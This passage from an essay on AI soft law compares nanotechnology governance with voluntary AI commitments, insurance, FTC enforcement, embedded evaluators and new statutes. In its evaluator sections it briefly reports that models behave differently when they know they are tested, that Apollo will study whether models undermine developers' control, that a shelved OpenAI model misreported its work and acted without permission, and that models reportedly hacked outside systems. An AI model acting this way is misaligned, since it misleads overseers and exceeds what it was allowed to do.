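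These certificates are aimed mainly at business customers. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) suggested that companies could require certification from their business partners. A large customer can ask to see the audit and refuse to sign a contract, so the scheme depends less on winning over the public. Marchant also thought research funders and journals could make compliance with a code a condition of grants or publication.

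### Liability and insurance

In his 2014 article on nanotechnology, Marchant argued that the threat of lawsuits gave companies a reason to join voluntary programmes. He thought lawsuits over injuries from nanomaterials were highly likely. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A company that had joined a risk management programme could cite this in its defence, while one that had declined would find it harder to explain why it had not taken the same precautions. Marchant later applied the argument to AI. If a company ignored a voluntary standard from a body such as the IEEE, an engineering society, a court could treat that as evidence of carelessness.

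This seems to conflict with the 2010 paper, which named plaintiffs' lawyers as a reason firms avoided EPA's programme. Both claims can be right, because fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to join risk management schemes while discouraging them from reporting what they know. A record of good safety practices helps a defendant show that it was careful, but toxicity data may help the plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger. Even good practices give only partial protection, since a court may decide that an industry's usual precautions were inadequate.

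The expected wave of lawsuits did not come, at least in the years when it might have helped these programmes. In *AI Insurance*, Tournas and Bowman (2021) found no public reports of significant claims over harm to human health from nanomaterials. Without such claims, companies had less reason to worry about how a court would view their precautions.

Insurers can apply pressure before anyone is hurt, by charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them. Marchant, citing his own 2014 article, wrote in 2019 that some insurers had required risk management programmes for nanotechnology. Tournas and Bowman's history offers less support for this claim. The reinsurer Munich Re, which insures other insurers, warned in 2002 that nanotechnology could bring new kinds of losses. Its competitor Swiss Re recommended precaution in 2004, and Lloyd's of London stressed in 2007 that risks differed between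 materials. All three had the mass litigation over asbestos in mind.

Most insurers nonetheless kept their existing policies with minor changes. Lexington Insurance, part of the American group AIG, introduced a policy called LexNanoShield in 2010 for companies whose main business was making nanomaterials, but apparently no longer offers it. Tournas and Bowman call the insurance sector "a pivotal player" in the governance of nanotechnology. They show that insurers studied the risks closely, but give no example of an insurer that made a manufacturer change its practices.

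They nevertheless expected insurers to become early "quasi-regulators" of AI by using their growing claims data to set premiums and conditions. By 2025 and 2026, some insurers were trying to avoid the risk. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broad AI exclusion for several types of liability policy, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Other firms began to sell cover tied to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

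The second approach is close to what Marchant had in mind, because a company must meet a voluntary standard to get something it wants. An exclusion leaves the company to pay for its own mistakes, which may make it more careful but gives it no standard to follow. Both approaches have less effect on a company that can afford to go without insurance, and neither can do much about harms for which nobody can successfully sue.

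### Holding companies to their promises

Marchant's 2019 paper also proposed a role for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publicly commits to a code of conduct and then ignores it, the FTC could treat the broken commitment as deception, even if the code itself is not legally binding.

The FTC's case against TRUSTe shows how a regulator can hold a certifier to its public claims. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over charges that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified every company annually but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The order became final in March 2015 (FTC 2015), after which each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000.

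The case is encouraging for Marchant's proposal because no general law required TRUSTe to recertify websites every year, and its own promise was enough basis for enforcement. But enforcement was slow, and by the time of the settlement the missed checks went back eight years. The promise was also unusually clear. An investigator can count missed annual reviews, but would struggle to prove that a company had broken a pledge to develop technology "responsibly". Enforcement of this kind may even lead companies to keep their commitments vague, or to make none.

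The FTC has used the same power against companies selling AI. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias, and the company settled. The case suggests that a specific public statement about an AI system's safety or fairness can have legal consequences. It supports Marchant's idea only indirectly, because it concerned a claim about a product rather than a commitment to follow a code.

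### The Governance Coordinating Committee

All these methods work better when people agree on which standard matters. An insurer or a judge can't easily hold a company to good practice if dozens of codes define it differently. To address this problem, Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee in a 2015 article on emerging technologies. They compared its role to an orchestra conductor's. Marchant's 2019 paper applied the proposal to AI.

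The committee would collect information on existing programmes, look for gaps and contradictions between them, and warn of problems that none of them covered. It would score programmes on how well they met their stated goals. It would bring companies, campaigners and officials together, help them negotiate solutions to particular problems, and act as a trusted source of information for journalists and the public. It would not replace the organisations that wrote the rules, and Marchant did not propose giving it any power to enforce them.

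Marchant acknowledged that basic questions were unanswered, including who would fund and staff the committee and how it would keep its reputation as an "honest broker". Funding is a serious difficulty, as it was for the Responsible NanoCode and the GoodNanoGuide. The committee's tasks could also conflict, because an organisation that receives a poor score from the committee may not want it to chair the organisation's next negotiation.

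In 2019, planning was under way for an international conference that might create a global committee for AI. No body with all the proposed functions appears to have followed, though other institutions have taken on some of them. Between 2019 and 2021, Marchant's centre at Arizona State University compiled a database of 634 AI soft law programmes, which served as the kind of clearinghouse he and Wallach had described. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on its governance. The panel provides expert assessment and the dialogue provides a forum for discussion, but neither is responsible for scoring voluntary programmes or resolving contradictions between them.

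## The argument carried over to AI, and the record of AI soft law

Marchant opened his 2019 paper on AI with Elon Musk's call for governments to regulate AI as they regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant thought comprehensive regulation was not feasible in the short term. AI has uses in many industries, so it falls under several agencies. Many worries about it, such as biased algorithms, unemployment and a future superintelligence, fall outside any agency's remit. The technology also develops faster than agencies can write rules, and its risks and benefits are uncertain. Governments compete over AI and don't want to slow their own companies. He concluded that soft law would be the default for most AI governance, with some piecemeal regulation of particular uses, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly designed response.

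The legal argument is weaker for AI than for nanotechnology. In 2010 Marchant and colleagues cited particular statutes and the findings an agency would have to make under them. The AI paper names no statute that would block a rule, and a legislature can fix a gap in an agency's authority by passing a law, so the argument is mostly a prediction about politics.

Marchant called soft law a "second best" solution and acknowledged its faults. The "good guys" comply but the "bad guys" do not, companies can use a code to look responsible, and vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. Soft law also reassures the public less than regulation does.

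However, he made little use of the nanotechnology record. The body of the paper mentions nanotechnology once, in a remark about insurers. The notes cite his 2014 article on liability and insurance, and a 2008 paper with Sylvester and Abbott for the idea that soft law gradually "hardens" into regulation. He left out the findings of the 2012 review, and described participation in voluntary schemes as "incomplete" without mentioning how few companies had joined EPA's programme. A year later, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) offered a fuller comparison, drawing on nanotechnology and three other fields.

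### How alike the two technologies are

Neither nanotechnology nor AI has an agreed definition, but this matters less for AI. Legislators in the European Union and California have identified the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. This is a rough measure of danger, but developers can tell whether they have crossed the threshold, whereas firms were sometimes unsure whether their products counted as nanotechnology. A clear threshold is as useful in a statute as in a voluntary code.

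AI models can be tested for hazards faster than nanomaterials, because an evaluator can run thousands of trials without waiting for an animal study. But a model may behave differently when it is being tested, which a nanoparticle does not. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Passing a screening test like the one behind the Tested NT mark would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a nanomaterial.

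Of the differences between AI and nanotechnology, the small number of leading AI developers most favours soft law. EPA had struggled to identify the firms handling nanomaterials. In September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary safety pact. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the pact as a formal endorsement of self-regulation. Officials and journalists can watch six companies fairly closely, and all six have the money and staff that many nanotechnology start-ups lacked. This advantage does not apply to the many businesses that build products on the companies' models, or to developers in other countries.

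The rapid development of AI is an argument against detailed statutes, but it is also a problem for voluntary standards. The IEEE started its AI ethics initiative in 2016 and planned to finish fourteen standards by the end of 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The severity of the possible harm from AI counts against relying on soft law. If half the firms in an industry follow a code on handling nanomaterials, their workers are safer even if the other half ignore it. Partial compliance offers much less protection against a catastrophe that one careless developer could cause, and Marchant listed existential risk among the dangers of AI.

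In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he described another difficulty. Guidelines work better when companies gain by following them, for instance by making their products compatible with other firms' products. But companies may have to give up profits to follow AI guidelines, such as profits from manipulating users.

Government interest in AI could help or hurt soft law. Many more officials pay attention to AI than ever did to nanotechnology, which makes the threat of regulation more serious. But Basu reports that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and companies have less reason to fear regulation from a government that wants them to move faster.

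Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI needs a purpose-built, or "sui generis", response, unlike self-driving vehicles and drones, which existing national agencies can oversee with some adjustments to the rules. The ICTA coalition had considered the same kind of response for nanotechnology and wanted binding law. Johnson and Bowman mainly had in mind international standards and bodies that bring together governments, companies and civil society, because treaties take years to negotiate and do not bind companies.

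Johnson and Bowman thought standards had done more than any other instrument to fill the gaps in nanotechnology governance. They also warned that a limited number of countries and organisations drafted them, and that participation fees can keep out those that cannot pay. The nanotechnology committee of the International Organization for Standardization had published 95 standards by November 2021, up from the 23 that Abbott and colleagues counted in 2012. The number of standards is good evidence that voluntary bodies can agree on terms and methods, but it is little evidence of whether companies use the standards.

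### The catalogue of 634 programmes

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Marchant and their team at Arizona State University searched for soft law programmes on AI governance that had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001, and coded each by 14 variables, such as type and origin, and by 93 themes and sub-themes.

*How soft law is used in AI governance*, which Gutierrez and Marchant wrote for Brookings to introduce the database, reports that about 90 percent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019. Governments alone had created 36 percent of them, which surprised Marchant. Most were statements of what ought to happen. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the project on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, together 79 percent of the total. It also counts 60 standards and only 16 certification or voluntary programmes, the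 category that would cover most of the nanotechnology schemes with any prospect of outside checks.

About 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned some mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Abbott and colleagues found no significant provision for monitoring in any of the eleven nanotechnology schemes, but they used a different test, so the higher figure for AI may not show an improvement. The catalogue's mechanisms include staff training, an internal committee, a budget and a senior manager who champions the issue, as well as verification by a third party. A company could have several of these without anyone outside knowing whether it kept its commitments. The researchers also coded the text of the programmes, so they recorded the mechanisms an organisation described rather than those it used.

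They proposed a remedy, "Soft Law 2.0", which builds incentives and mechanisms into a programme from the start. Marchant had already suggested most of the incentives, such as access to insurance. Another is the chance to avoid stricter regulation. The project's example is the video game industry, which set up its own age ratings to avoid government regulation. To carry out the programme, an organisation would choose from the catalogue's list of internal and external mechanisms.

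The advice is sensible, but it leaves open who would make an organisation follow it. A company that wants a code for show has no reason to add an outside auditor. The video game example depended on a government that might otherwise have stepped in.

### Companies' record on their promises

The catalogue stops before the best-known promises by AI companies. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on safety.

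Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

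The sixteen companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17 percent, or eight of a possible 48 points across three indicators.

These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Some of the zeros went to firms that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's conduct, because the company might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, suited to each kind of company, with a public report after six months.

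The audit still goes further than the 2012 nanotechnology review by scoring individual companies. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 percent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. This fits the idea that soft law works better on a few large, closely watched companies, although such companies may also score higher because they have more staff to write public documents.

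Companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty eventually agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Publication was the easiest part of the promise for outsiders to check. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

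### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026 two developers had let outside evaluators work on their premises, which went well beyond anything in the nanotechnology record. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff at Anthropic had company equipment and access to internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company.

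In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. None of the eleven nanotechnology schemes is known to have produced such a public disagreement between a company and its reviewer.

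Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, however. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. EPA had faced similar limits on what it could publish, but it also had legal powers to act on what it saw, whereas METR can only publish.

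The second scheme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named four assessors. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

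Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge, but thought it plausibly satisfied the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. Both judgements can be right, because a promise to have evaluators is much easier to keep than a promise about what they may see.

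A company's internal standards can also affect what it releases. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

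This is better evidence than a published code, because OpenAI gave up a product launch that no regulator had told it to cancel. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results, so the case shows only that such a system can work when managers want it to. The day after the announcement, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

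### From voluntary commitments to statute

Marchant's forecast has been more accurate for the United States than for Europe. The European Commission proposed a comprehensive AI regulation in April 2021, just over two years after his paper, though no disaster had prompted it. The resulting AI Act entered into force in August 2024. When the Act was still a draft, Johnson and Bowman expected only Europe to have comprehensive legislation in the shorter term, but South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024.

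Putting the European law into practice has taken longer. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment that month had postponed the law's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Slow voluntary standard-setting had therefore held up binding law, although advocates of soft law usually argue that it can fill the gap while legislation catches up.

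In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The AI policy publication *Transformer* judged that Democrats' winning both houses in the November elections had made strong legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The September accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

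American states moved first. Marchant's 2019 example of soft law hardening was a 2018 California resolution "expressing support" for the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that AI researchers had agreed on at a 2017 conference. The resolution placed no duties on anyone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is a much better example. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, much as companies had promised to do in Seoul, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. New York enacted a similar law that December.

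California's law is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by enforced self-regulation, since each company writes its own rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. It also avoids some of the uncertainty in Marchant's proposal for FTC enforcement. California enacted the law sixteen months after the Seoul summit, whereas EPA issued its mandatory reporting rule nine years after launching its stewardship programme. But companies can still write undemanding frameworks.

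Marchant has continued to defend soft law. In a 2021 article for the Carnegie Council, he wrote that it was neither reasonable nor responsible to wait for legislation, and that soft law worked best when it had credible indirect enforcement and people saw it as legitimate. He pointed to stem cell research, where leading journals require authors to show that they followed agreed standards. He also cited nanotechnology, saying that the United States still had no hard law specific to it. He overlooked EPA's 2011 rule on carbon nanotubes and its 2017 reporting rule, although Congress had indeed passed no general statute on nanomaterials. In *Soft Law 2.0*, Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) again presented soft law as an "agile and effective" approach to AI. Two years later, California made developers' safety frameworks enforceable.
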